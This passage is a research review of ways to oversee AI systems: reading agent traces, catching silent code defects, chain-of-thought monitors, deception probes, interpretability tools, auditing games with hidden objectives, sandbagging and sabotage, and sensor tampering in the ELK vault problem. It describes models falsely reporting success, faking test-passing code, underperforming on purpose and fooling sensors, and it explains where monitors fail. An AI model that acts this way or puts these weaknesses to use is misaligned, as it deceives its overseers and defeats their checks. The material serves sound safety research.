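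The failed pizza order had a simpler cause. The participant had added garlic puffs and fries to the order, and the log recorded three items in the cart. The participant believed the log, but the cart in the browser contained only two items. Like the valve light at Three Mile Island, the log did not depend on the result it was supposed to report. A more detailed log would have helped only if it had included the contents of the cart.

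The second study tested three shorter summaries. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions, a text version linked each statement to screenshots, and a specification listed the assumptions the agent had made and what had to be true for the answer to be right. Participants then judged whether the agent's answers were correct.

| Summary | Judged correctly when the answer was wrong | Judged correctly when the answer was right | Average time |
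|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Text with links | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. A sensible plan is weak evidence of a correct answer, since an agent can follow it and still misread a page. The specification may have worked better because it directed people's attention to the outcome. But each summary was paired with its own three tasks, which may have differed in difficulty, and people also spent longer on the specification.

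For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the specification with the full trace and linked each requirement to the relevant steps and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with this interface and four with the original trace. Half the answers were wrong.

People took an average of 230 seconds to identify a wrong answer with the new interface, compared with 271 seconds with the original trace. The difference is about two-thirds of a standard deviation (g = −0.65), but the 95% confidence interval, −1.54 to 0.12, includes no effect. Accuracy hardly changed, with 37 of 48 judgements correct instead of 35 (g = 0.18). The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface, and that accuracy rose only because they rejected two correct answers with the original trace and none with the new interface.

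When people missed an error, however, their average confidence rose from 3.6 with the old interface to 4.8 with the new one, on a seven-point scale (g = 0.85, with an interval from 0.01 to 1.88). The green ticks beside the requirements may be partly responsible. The researchers had prepared them by hand from the agent's trace, so a requirement that the trace wrongly recorded as met still got a tick. Because the trace and the checklist shared this common-cause failure, their agreement was no evidence that the agent had succeeded. Participants could also use the web freely, and many redid the task themselves. This gave them the same independent check with both interfaces, which may be why accuracy was so similar.

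A better layout helps people find what a trace contains. In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) asked eight people to look up facts in agent traces, such as how the agent had spent its time. With a new display, they took 90 seconds per question instead of 145 and answered 93% correctly instead of 80%, although part of the accuracy gain is due to one score of 50% on the old display. Catching an error is harder than looking up a fact, because the trace may not contain evidence of the error.

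### Silent defects in finished code

The hardest errors to catch are silent defects, faults in finished work that set off no warning and pass the checks provided. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) planted them in programs that an AI agent wrote for 36 people with at least basic programming skills. Each person did six short tasks. The agent's code was correct in two, had a silent defect in two, and had a defect that made the checks fail in two. The researchers told participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and ask the agent questions.

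Participants resolved the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round of three tasks, their confidence averaged 4.12 when they failed and 4.30 when they succeeded, so an organisation that asked people how sure they were would learn almost nothing about which programs still had defects.

Time spent on a task was a better sign of whether people had resolved the defect. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they resolved it and 5.8 minutes on the others. Some of the extra time probably went into fixing the defect, so the figures do not show that slower checking would have caught more. Advanced programmers also resolved more of the defects than beginners did (57% versus 17%), but these groups had only seven and six people.

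Dissanayake and colleagues also traced how far people got in each task.

| Stage reached | Tasks (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Did any checking beyond the required checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Resolved it | 26 |

Participants resolved two more defects in other ways. Most failures happened before participants had seen any evidence of a defect, and relatively few happened because they misread the evidence. In 23 tasks, participants did only generic checks, such as rerunning the example provided or asking the agent to check its own code.

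One task shows why generic checks fail. The program was supposed to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but a planted defect made it ignore refunds. The correct and faulty programs give the same result on an example without refunds, so rerunning that example doesn't reveal the defect. With a charge of $50 and a refund of $50, the correct program gives zero and the faulty one gives $50. A person has to think of a test like this or find the mistake by reading the code.

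After people received feedback on their solutions to the first three tasks, the share of silent defects they resolved rose from 28% to 51%. Practice may also have contributed to this improvement. They did not check more often, but more of their checks were relevant and they recognised more of the defects. Their confidence did not change significantly, even though many had just learned that they had missed something.

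A visible failure may make people more careful for a short time. People resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when a correct task came in between. The first figure comes from 12 people. The second comes from only six people and 11 defects, so a single defect changes it by nine percentage points. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. Another reason for caution is that people resolved about 39% of silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round. If the extra care had simply worn off, detection should have returned to roughly that level.

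### The system's own account and measured results

*LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) describes TiCoder, a four-step system that helps people judge AI-written code.

1. A language model writes several candidate programs and several tests from a programmer's request.
2. The computer runs every test on every candidate.
3. TiCoder picks the test that divides the candidates most evenly and asks the programmer whether its result is what they want.
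4. It discards the candidates that conflict with the answer, and can then ask about another test.

Suppose a programmer wants a function that accepts two groups of lowercase letters joined by an underscore. TiCoder might show the programmer the string "aa_bb_cc". If the programmer answers that the function should not accept it, TiCoder discards every candidate program that does. If each answer eliminates half the candidates, three answers reduce eight programs to one. In an experiment with 15 programmers, those using TiCoder were significantly more likely to judge the code correctly, and they reported less mental effort. In a separate test with a simulated user who always answered correctly, answering up to five questions raised the accuracy of the first suggestion by about 46 percentage points. Real users would probably gain less because they make mistakes.

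TiCoder's tests came from the same model as the code, so they were not independent. The independent information came from running the programs and from the programmer, who knew what the function should do. TiCoder also replaced a difficult question, whether a program is correct, with an easy one about a single result. The participants who faced silent defects had to invent a revealing test themselves, and in 34 of their 43 failures they never produced evidence that exposed the defect. However, if all of TiCoder's candidate programs make the same mistake, no test will distinguish them on that point, and the programmer may never get a question about it.

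Tests can also be wrong. *Between the Commits* (2026) examined 105 occasions on which an AI system wrote code for a project without human programmers. On 15 of them, a test failed because of a genuine error that the system later corrected. The error was in the test in eight cases and in the code in four. In the other three, the system had not updated a test after a correct change, so the test was at fault in 11 of the 15 cases. An operator who assumed that every failed test meant faulty code would often have changed the wrong thing. The study could count only errors that made a test fail, so it does not estimate how many errors the tests missed.

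An agent's mistake can carry over into its log, its summary and any checklist based on them, but not into a measurement of the result, such as the contents of the cart page. People used such evidence well when it directly showed whether something was right, as with raw data in the alarm experiments.

Measurements have a different weakness, because they can confirm the answer to the wrong question. In the aquarium task, the agent assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents pay different prices. Anyone who checked its figures against the aquarium's website would have found that they matched the non-resident prices. Only 2 of the 12 participants noticed the assumption, one because the agent asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. The later interface listed the agent's assumptions to help with such cases, and participants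 valued the list. An agent's account can reveal choices that a person might want to change, but it is poor evidence that the agent carried them out. The final interface used the account for both purposes, since its ticks came from the agent's trace. None of these experiments tested ticks based on a separate measurement, such as a count of the items on the cart page.

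## Reading a model's reasoning and internal activity

Operators of a language model can read the reasoning it writes before it answers and record the activations inside its network. Programmed controllers had no equivalent of either. Both channels can reveal a problem when the answer itself looks fine. However, the written reasoning may omit what determined the answer, and people need another tool to interpret the activations.

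### What written reasoning leaves out

A language model writes in tokens, each a word or part of one, and every new token depends on the text so far. A reasoning model writes a working text before its answer, so the working text can influence the answer. But much of the computation happens in the activations, and the model can use a fact without writing it down. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), training in effect searches for whatever reasoning best helps the model reach a good answer, and that reasoning need not be a full account of how the model got there.

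*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an omission. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but its background instructions included a formula that rewarded even numbers. The model always gave an odd number without the formula, but with it the model nearly always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. The effect depended on small details of the prompt and did not seem to recur on the public version of the model, so the example shows that such omissions happen but not how often.

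A model's final answer can leave out even more than its reasoning does. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) studies models that pass their data through the same layers several times. In several examples, the reasoning explicitly linked the answer to a cue in the question, but the final answer omitted that link. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines similar gaps in other reasoning models.

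People can also misread the reasoning. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, took the reasoning that two models had written for simple maths problems, deleted one sentence at a time, and had the model rewrite a later sentence. If the later sentence changed in meaning, the deleted one had influenced it. They then asked 80 people to pick, from four earlier sentences, the only one that had influenced the later sentence. People chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Even on questions where at least half of them agreed, the most popular choice was right only about 40% of the time.

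One example suggests why the task was so hard. A remark about breaking the problem down step by step influenced the later sentence, "Each sprint is 60 meters," rather than the earlier sentence that gave the distance. Without the remark, the model wrote about something else next. The test measured whether people knew what made the model write a particular sentence, not whether they could follow the argument. It is good evidence against reading the text as a causal history, but weaker evidence about whether a reader would notice a plan to cheat.

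### Why incomplete reasoning can still be useful

An operator usually needs to know only enough about the computation to tell that something is wrong. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that skips "2 × 2 = 4" while working through a long multiplication. Its text is incomplete, but any reader who knows that 2 × 2 = 4 can follow it.

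Omissions are more serious when they hide a harmful decision. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) says that whenever a harmful action requires reasoning, the incriminating part must appear in the text in a form the monitor can read. This is more likely for a complicated scheme than for a simple lie, because the model may be unable to work out the scheme without writing. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* adds that current models have trouble controlling what they write in their chains of thought.

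### Monitors that see reasoning, actions or both

*Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, compares monitors with different access. Its 13 evaluations establish the truth in three ways, without relying on the model's reasoning.

- They change the input, for example by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question, and measure whether the model's answers shift. The monitor has to detect that the hint mattered.
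- They set maths and physics problems that experts believe are solvable only with certain theorems. If the model gets the right answer, the monitor should find one of those theorems in its work.
- They set tasks with a known outcome, such as a programming task that is impossible to do honestly. If the tests pass, the model must have cheated.

The monitor was usually another model, GPT-5 Thinking. It received either the reasoning alone, the actions alone (commands to other software, their results and the final answer), or everything. Its score was the hit rate multiplied by the share of normal cases it did not flag, so a monitor that guessed at random would score 0.25.

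Monitors that saw only the reasoning did much better than monitors that saw only the actions, and those that saw everything generally did best, so an extra channel improved detection in this case. Longer reasoning also tended to give higher scores. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was an exception, because its reasoning was the least informative of any model tested, although its actions were relatively easy to monitor.

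Scores also varied by task, and were very low when the monitor had to detect whether a model had changed its judgement of a personal dispute to please the user. In another evaluation, models had tools that did not work or lacked essential information, and some falsely reported success. Some of these lies left no evidence in the reasoning, probably because a model can claim to have finished a task without planning the claim first.

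The scores make the monitors look more reliable than they would be in practice, partly because a score does not depend on how common misbehaviour is. When misbehaviour is rare, most alarms can be false even from a monitor that scores 0.98. Guan and colleagues say false alarms have not been a major problem in OpenAI's use of similar monitors, but they did not adjust the monitors in the study to ordinary traffic.

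The other reason is that the tests with hints require only a minimum number of hits. In one worked example, a model picks the hinted option 25% of the time without the hint and 85% of the time with it. The researchers can attribute at least 60 of those 85 percentage points to the hint, so a monitor that flags 71% of the hinted answers gets a perfect score for hits. If the model actually followed the hint 80% of the time, that monitor could have missed a quarter of those cases.

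In April 2026, OpenAI released most of the datasets and said it had added results to its published reports on several models, including GPT-5.4. It also corrected a result in which a monitor's scores on a test for deliberate underperformance had seemed to fall late in a training run, as if the model's reasoning was becoming less informative. Guan and colleagues traced the drop to random variation, which made the model look as if it was underperforming on purpose when by then it rarely was. The monitor lost marks for not detecting this apparent underperformance. The new method uses one part of the data to decide whether the behaviour is real and another to score the monitor. It leaves too few valid cases late in the run to report a score.

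### What this means for a human reader

A person would probably catch less than these monitors did. Each monitor was checking for a specified behaviour, whereas an operator may have to watch for anything unusual. The monitors could also read every word of every text, while people in experiments found long reasoning overwhelming. More capable monitors generally did better, and giving a monitor more time to think helped more when it could see the reasoning.

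All the monitors and most of the models they watched came from OpenAI, so shared writing habits may have inflated the scores. Those habits could also cause a common-cause failure, in which the monitor accepts an error because it would have made the same one. A human reader might have an advantage because they would not share those habits, but they might not understand the shorthand.

These results are a good reason to have an automatic monitor read the reasoning and pass suspicious cases to a person. The person could then ask the model follow-up questions, such as whether it used the hint. Asking such questions improved detection in OpenAI's preliminary tests, but the reasoning the model wrote before answering them helped the monitor more than the answers did.

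### Probes

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations. To build one that detects deception, they might record a model's activations while it follows instructions to be honest, and again while it follows instructions to deceive. Each recording is a list of numbers, x. Training finds a weight for each number so that the score

w · x + b

is high for the deceptive examples and low for the honest ones. (The dot means multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results, and b is a constant.) The probe then raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The calculation is so cheap that a company could run it on every token.

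A probe responds to any difference between the two sets of examples it was trained on, not just the intended one. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) found that probes trained only on neutrally worded examples learned shortcuts and failed after trivial changes to the text. Adding examples in four writing styles made them work in new styles. Even then, they detected whether the model had been instructed to deceive, not whether it had deceived anyone. An operator could use such a probe as a warning about intent, but would need another channel to check whether an answer was false.

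Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found that the wording of the training instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in how well probes performed. They measured performance as the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive response scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. A single probe for all types of deception raised that chance by only 3.2 percentage points, compared with 10.8 points when they picked the best probe for each type afterwards. An operator would need to know in advance what kind of deception to expect to get the larger gain. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that probes catch deception that the model's text does not reveal, but describes the results of earlier comparisons between probes and text-only monitors as mixed.

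### Sparse autoencoders

A probe detects only what its developers trained it to detect. A sparse autoencoder is meant for cases where nobody knows what to look for. It splits each activation into parts, called features, that people may be able to label. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) gives the standard version. An encoder turns the activation x into a longer list h, and a decoder uses h to produce x̂, an approximation of x:

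h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)

x̂ = W_D h + b_D

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and training sets the values of W and b to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The first term penalises differences between x and x̂. Each entry of h is one feature, and the second term adds up these entries to penalise having many features active at once. The coefficient λ sets the strength of this penalty. A person or, more often, a language model then reads passages that activate a feature and writes a label for it, such as "criticism of governments". To test the label, a model uses it to predict which new passages will activate the feature, and the score is the share of correct predictions.

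A feature's label can score well and still be misleading. *DECODE* (2026) describes features that seem to track a concept but have arbitrary exceptions, for which a different feature is active instead. Suppose a feature labelled "European capitals" is active for every capital except Lisbon, and Lisbon makes up 2% of the mentions. The label would still predict 98% of the mentions correctly, but an alarm based on the feature would miss every mention of Lisbon. Checking features one by one does not reveal the problem. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) also attributes most of the variation in scores to how researchers calculate them.

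### Turning activations into text

A newer tool, the natural language autoencoder, describes activations in sentences. It consists of two language models that begin as copies of the model under study. One turns an activation into a short text, and the other reconstructs the activation from that text alone. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the pair to make the reconstruction as accurate as possible, and the best versions captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

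The training does not require the descriptions to be true, and they often contain false claims. For a passage about Korean history, the tool's description included a false claim that the text mentioned a particular historical source. Claims were more often right when they concerned the general theme rather than details, or when they recurred at neighbouring tokens.

The tool writes about 500 tokens of description for each token it examines. For a 1,000-token answer, it would write about 375,000 words, which would take a person about 25 hours to read. People therefore have to choose which tokens to examine or let another model search the output.

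Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the tool to look for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. They sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if any of the 50 descriptions suggested such awareness. With 50 chances per transcript, even rare errors can cause false alarms. In real coding sessions, the rule flagged 2 of 50 transcripts, both about designing tests. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested.

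The tool therefore seems to detect something the written text leaves out. On a blackmail test, however, it flagged fewer transcripts than the model's own words did, partly because the 50 sampled tokens often missed the relevant passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the figures are not calibrated, so they are useful mainly for comparing situations.

### The 2025 auditing game

In an auditing game, researchers train a model to have a hidden flaw, and other people try to find it without knowing what it is. The researchers can then count misses, as with planted errors.

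For its 2025 game, Anthropic trained a model to exploit errors in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The training documents described a fictional academic paper listing 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as a liking for recipes with chocolate. The company then trained the model to act on 47 of them while concealing why. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026) that three of the four teams found the hidden objective. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, success at this task before 2026 depended crucially on access to the training data, which included those documents. People who supervise commercial models normally lack this access.

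The game shows that people can find a hidden objective in a model trained to conceal it, but it provides little evidence of how often they would succeed. Three of the four teams succeeded, so the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is 19% to 99%, even if we treat the teams as a random sample of auditors. All four teams also examined the same model and knew that it was hiding something. Four teams are too few to compare tools, too. If the tools made no difference and one team failed, each team would have a one in four chance of being that team, so a failure by a team that lacked access would be weak evidence that access matters.

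People cannot play the same game twice, because they would already know the answer, so Anthropic built an AI agent that could repeat it. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent succeeded 13% of the time, and that combining the findings of many agents working in parallel raised the success rate to 42%. If the agents' successes were independent, at least one of four agents would succeed 43% of the time (1 − 0.87⁴). The agents in the larger groups must therefore have tended to make the same mistakes, or the step that combined their findings must have missed correct ones. Anthropic notes that single agents often fixated on an early hypothesis.

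Human auditors did worse in another game, in which some models deliberately underperformed on tests. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) reports that the auditors classified only two of five models correctly in the second phase. They had relied heavily on transcripts, where harmless models often looked suspicious because of odd habits they had been given as distractions. In an analysis done after the auditors knew the answers, probes worked much better than methods that used only the model's text. Training the models further on the test tasks and watching for a jump in their scores worked best.

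### Whether more tools find more flaws

Sheshadri and colleagues compared tools on 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or inventing citations. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. Every set included chatting with the model, and most added one other tool. The investigator then made ten guesses and succeeded if any was right.

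| Tool added to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Model continues a raw text, with many prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Model writes the user's next message, with many prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Investigator supplies the start of the answer, with many prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three methods without a helper model | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Transcripts from an automatic behaviour test | 30.9% |
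| Altering activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

Adding tools did not always raise the success rate. Tools that used activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by almost four percentage points on models trained more strongly against confessing. On the hardest group, the investigator did worse with 9 of the 12 tools than with chat alone, and no tool improved its success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points.

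The failures fit the three preconditions for monitoring. Sometimes the investigator did not collect the evidence. In two-thirds of the runs that offered the plain text-continuation tool, it never used the tool, which helps explain why a helper model made such a difference. Sometimes one tool distracted it from another. With the ready-made transcripts, it questioned the model only about a third as often. It found excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs instead of 17, but found a hidden concern for animal welfare in 37 runs instead of 60. In other runs, it saw the evidence and misinterpreted it. For example, a sparse autoencoder showed a feature about the input and output formats of programming problems, but the investigator did not work out that the model was faking solutions to pass tests.

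The study counted hits but not false alarms, so the investigator could make nine wrong guesses without penalty. A real auditor would have to investigate each of them. The investigator was also a fairly small model, and a more capable one might use the tools better.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the 2025 game with a different investigator. The natural language autoencoder helped the investigator find the hidden objective without training data, but a sparse autoencoder did not reliably help in any setup. Investigators that could search only the early training documents did better than those that could search all the data, because those with full access mostly looked in the later data, where they expected the flaw to be.

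In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a human auditor working with an AI agent. The agent produced about 2,100 transcripts for each of five models, three of which the team had trained to sabotage Anthropic's work. The auditor identified all five correctly within two hours. The agent's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had usually scored the incriminating transcripts correctly, but they did not stand out in the averages because even the harmless models often behaved oddly. The auditor found them by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

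Someone guessing would get all five right one time in 32, so the result is unlikely to be luck, but it comes from a single expert auditor. The saboteurs also had no training in hiding what they did, and one wrote in its reasoning that it had a hidden goal of sabotage. The audit still shows a useful way to divide the work, with software ranking thousands of transcripts and a person reading the most suspicious ones.

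In all these audits, researchers had trained the flaws into the models. Sheshadri and colleagues note that such training may leave unusually clear signs in the activations. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) likewise says it is unclear whether tools that help in these audits also help with flaws that arise naturally.

### How to check a reading

An engineer can test a thermometer in ice water, where it should read 0°C. There is no similar reference for what a model's internal activity represents, and agreement between readers cannot replace one. In *C²R* (2026), three people and a language model used labels to predict when features would be active, and their predictions matched 97.3% of the time. This shows that the language model can substitute for people when applying the labels, but the predictions could match just as closely if the labels were wrong.

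Researchers can check some claims in a description of an activation against the text the model was reading, which is how Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found the false claims about Korean history. But the claims that matter most to an operator are about the model's intentions, and a tool that describes text accurately may not describe intentions as well.

Another method is to change what the reading refers to and see whether the model's behaviour changes as expected. When Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet, descriptions of its activations suggested that it planned to rhyme with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the description to refer to a mouse, converted the difference back into activations and added it to the model's own. The model then stopped using "rabbit" and often ended the line with "mouse" or "house", though the change worked only about half the time. OpenAI's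 hint tests apply the same idea to written reasoning, since they establish whether the hint affected the answer before checking whether a monitor can tell.

A second method of interpretation can help when a reading is ambiguous. In one test, a calculation tool returned 492, but Opus 4.6 reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. Descriptions of its activations referred to deception, but only at the point where it gave the answer. They also suggested that the model had worked out 491 before using the tool. An analysis of which features had influenced the answer supported this, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had noticed the conflict but had not planned to deceive.

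The most convincing check of the descriptions came from the training data. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model had classified the user early on as a non-native English speaker. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training examples, and they found some with questions translated into English but answers left in the original language.

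## When a learned system can affect its own sensors

The ice on flight 888T and the evaporating water at Fukushima made instruments give wrong readings by accident. But when developers train a system to produce good readings, or choose its actions because they lead to good readings, an action that improves only the reading counts as a success. Training then makes such actions more common.

### The robot hand and the camera

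OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a way to train simulated robots without writing down a goal. A person watched two short video clips and picked the one closer to the desired behaviour. The software inferred a reward that would explain these choices, and the robot learned by trial and error to increase it. About 900 choices were enough to teach one robot a backflip.

A robot hand that was supposed to grasp objects instead learned to move between the camera and the object, so that in the video it seemed to be holding the object. The robot tried many movements, and training reinforced the ones people preferred, so it could learn this without any idea of a camera or a judge.

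People could not tell from a single flat picture whether the hand was around the object or in front of it. Engineers know this observability problem from ordinary machines. The researchers solved it by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth. The researchers could choose the right cue because they had already recognised the trick and understood how it worked.

### A vault guarded by an AI

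Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, ask what to do when people cannot recognise the trick. They wrote the report for the Alignment Research Center, which works on making AI systems safe. In their example, a vault that protects a diamond has so many sensors and mechanical defences that people cannot operate it well, so they have an AI run it. The argument has five steps.

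1. Developers train a model, the predictor, to forecast what the camera will show after any given sequence of actions.
2. A computer searches through many sequences and gets a forecast for each.
3. People judge the forecast views, and the system carries out a sequence that leads to a good one.
4. Many sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so they can judge these only by the view.
5. The view looks good if the diamond is safe. It looks equally good if the actions replace the diamond with a fake or make the camera show a false picture, and the search has no way to prefer the safe diamond.

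The argument assumes that the search is wide enough to reach action sequences that fool the camera, and that the predictor forecasts their results correctly, but it doesn't require the AI to want to steal anything.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) makes the stronger claim that, for a system that learns from rewards, the policy with the highest long-term reward is to take control of the reward mechanism. It compares such a system to a bear cub that performs for fish until it is strong enough to take them. The claim is about the best possible policy, but training often stops at one that is merely good, so the argument doesn't establish when, or whether, a particular system would start tampering.

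### What more sensors can do

Extra sensors reduce the number of sequences that look good. Suppose that one sequence in 1,000 makes the camera show a perfect but false picture, and therefore always gets the top rating. If we tested the camera on random sequences, we would find it 99.9% reliable. But a system that searches through 1,000 sequences has a 63% chance of finding at least one that produces a false picture (1 − 0.999^1,000), and it would then choose that sequence.

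If one sequence in 1,000 also fools a second sensor, independently of the first, only one in a million fools both. The chance that a search of 1,000 sequences includes one that fools both drops to 0.1%, but a search of a million brings it back to 63%. As with ordinary faults, a common cause also reduces the benefit. For example, some sequences might corrupt the computer that records both sensors.

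How much a new sensor helps also depends on how hard the real task is. Suppose the system picks at random among sequences that look good, of which 100 protect the diamond and 10 are fakes that fool the sensors. It picks a fake 9% of the time. A new sensor that exposes nine of the ten fakes lowers this to 1%. But if the thief is so skilled that no sequence protects the diamond, the one remaining fake is the only sequence that looks good, and the system picks it every time.

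Christiano and colleagues think it is sensible to install many independent sensors, but they do not want to rely on them. They want a method that works even in the worst case, and sensors that are adequate for one system may not be adequate for a more capable one. They also think it would be dangerous to depend on adding sensors faster than a powerful system finds ways around them. A person who visits the vault also counts as a sensor, and they worry that a system could incapacitate the visitor and write the visitor's report itself.

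Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* compares detecting sensor tampering to testing whether a number is prime. Fermat's test checks a number n by raising another number a to the power n − 1 and dividing by n. If n is prime and a is not a multiple of it, the remainder is always 1. Most other numbers fail the test, but 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17, passes for every a that shares no factor with it. Repeating the test with more such values is like adding duplicate sensor channels. Mathematicians have stronger tests that catch numbers like 561, but nobody knows whether an equally dependable test exists for tampering.

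### Asking the model what it has worked out

Christiano and colleagues would rather use information the predictor already has. If a sequence of actions disconnects the camera from the room, the predictor must account for the disconnection to forecast the picture correctly. They therefore want to train an additional part, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the vault. People could then reject a plan without understanding how it tampers with the camera.

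The reporter is hard to train because people can supply correct answers only for situations they understand. It could get those answers right either by translating the predictor's information into human terms or by working out what a person would believe after watching the video. The two methods agree in those situations and differ only when the video fools people, which is when the operator needs the reporter. If people label some training examples wrongly, the second method scores better because it repeats their mistakes.

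A reporter of this kind would be worse than useless as an extra channel because it would agree with the camera whenever the camera was misleading, much as the second water-level gauge at Fukushima agreed with the first.

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for training methods that would avoid this. It received 197 proposals and gave 56 of them a total of $274,000 in prizes and honourable mentions, according to its *ELK prize results*. For each main type of proposal, it also described a case in which that type would fail.

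One proposal is for developers to penalise sudden changes in a reporter's answers. In its example, a thief puts a screen showing a false picture in front of the camera, and does it faster on each attempt, until the screen goes up between two frames and the camera no longer catches it. A truthful reporter would answer almost identically just before and just after that point, whereas one that imitates people would suddenly switch from "stolen" to "safe". However, the predictor might store its information in something like sentences, where adding "not" is a tiny change that reverses the meaning. A truthful reporter's answers could then also jump. Such counterexamples show that a method isn't guaranteed to work, but not that it would usually fail.

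### Sensors added later, kept hidden or costly to fool

People who are more optimistic about sensors point out that operators do not have to reveal all of them in advance. For example, someone could X-ray the vault after the system has acted. Actions that the search chose for their effect on the camera might not fool an X-ray machine. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) likewise notes that failures that none of a system's current measurements can detect surface when someone adds a monitor, when harm appears or when a person audits the output.

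Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* says that checking with later experiments may work in practice, but it gives cases where this would fail. The system may have tampered with the equipment that records the new experiment. If another AI designs the experiment, the experiment might itself cause the tampering it appears to reveal, which would make any vault look suspicious.

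Because an experiment can also fake evidence of tampering in an untouched vault, investigators might suspect only vaults where a short experiment exposes a problem. But suppose that a system that spends 10N + 100 steps on tampering leaves a vault that takes N steps to expose. After 200 steps of tampering, exposure takes 10 steps. After 1,100 steps, it takes 100, which is no quicker than faking evidence of tampering from scratch. The worst tampering would then look no more suspicious than an untouched vault. Later checks may also come too late to recover the diamond.

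Operators can also hide some sensors from the system. The Alignment Research Center objects that a capable system might notice the hidden sensors, or guess where they are from the operator's past habits, and predict their readings too. Operators can make this harder by controlling what data the system receives and by inspecting at random times and places.

A sensor remains an independent check only if its readings are kept out of both the model's inputs and the ratings used to train it. Suppose the vault has a hidden scale under the diamond, and people give a plan a low rating whenever the scale registers a missing weight. The system never sees the scale, but training still favours plans that keep the weight right, including plans that replace the diamond with a stone of the same weight.

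Operators can also choose sensors that are hard to fool. Making a fake diamond that passes a weighing, an X-ray and a jeweller's inspection may be harder than protecting the real one. If so, a search for the easiest plan that looks good will select one that protects the real diamond. This seems a good approach for tasks that the system can do honestly with moderate effort. It works less well for nearly impossible tasks, where faking may be easier however good the sensors are. Operators also have to keep reassessing whether faking is harder than doing the task as systems become more capable.

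The disagreement is partly about the standard of proof. These replies could prevent a lot of tampering by the systems people build. The Alignment Research Center does not estimate how likely its counterexamples are, but it wants a method that would still work if they occurred.

### A benchmark for measurement tampering

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023), from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, turned the vault problem into a test for language models. It introduced four datasets in which every example has several measurements and a true outcome.

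| Dataset | True outcome | Measurements | Prediction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | A short program leaves the diamond in a simulated vault | Three printed properties of the vault's contents | 0.97 |
| Stories | An AI in a story really earns its profit target | What GPT-4 expects three audits to find | 0.92 |
| Text properties | A text meets a certain condition | Three features that a rewritten version should then have | 0.84 |
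| Programs | A program is correct | Results of 5 to 10 tests | 0.77 |

The last column shows how well a model could predict individual measurements, measured as the chance that it ranks a positive case above a negative one. Guessing would score 0.5.

In a small set of simple examples, the measurements were always right. In the rest, the measurements were sometimes all positive even though the true outcome was negative. The task was to tell these fake successes from real ones without any labelled examples of fakes. In the diamond training data outside the simple set, 40% of examples were real successes and 10% were fakes, so someone who assumed success whenever all the measurements were positive would have been wrong one time in five.

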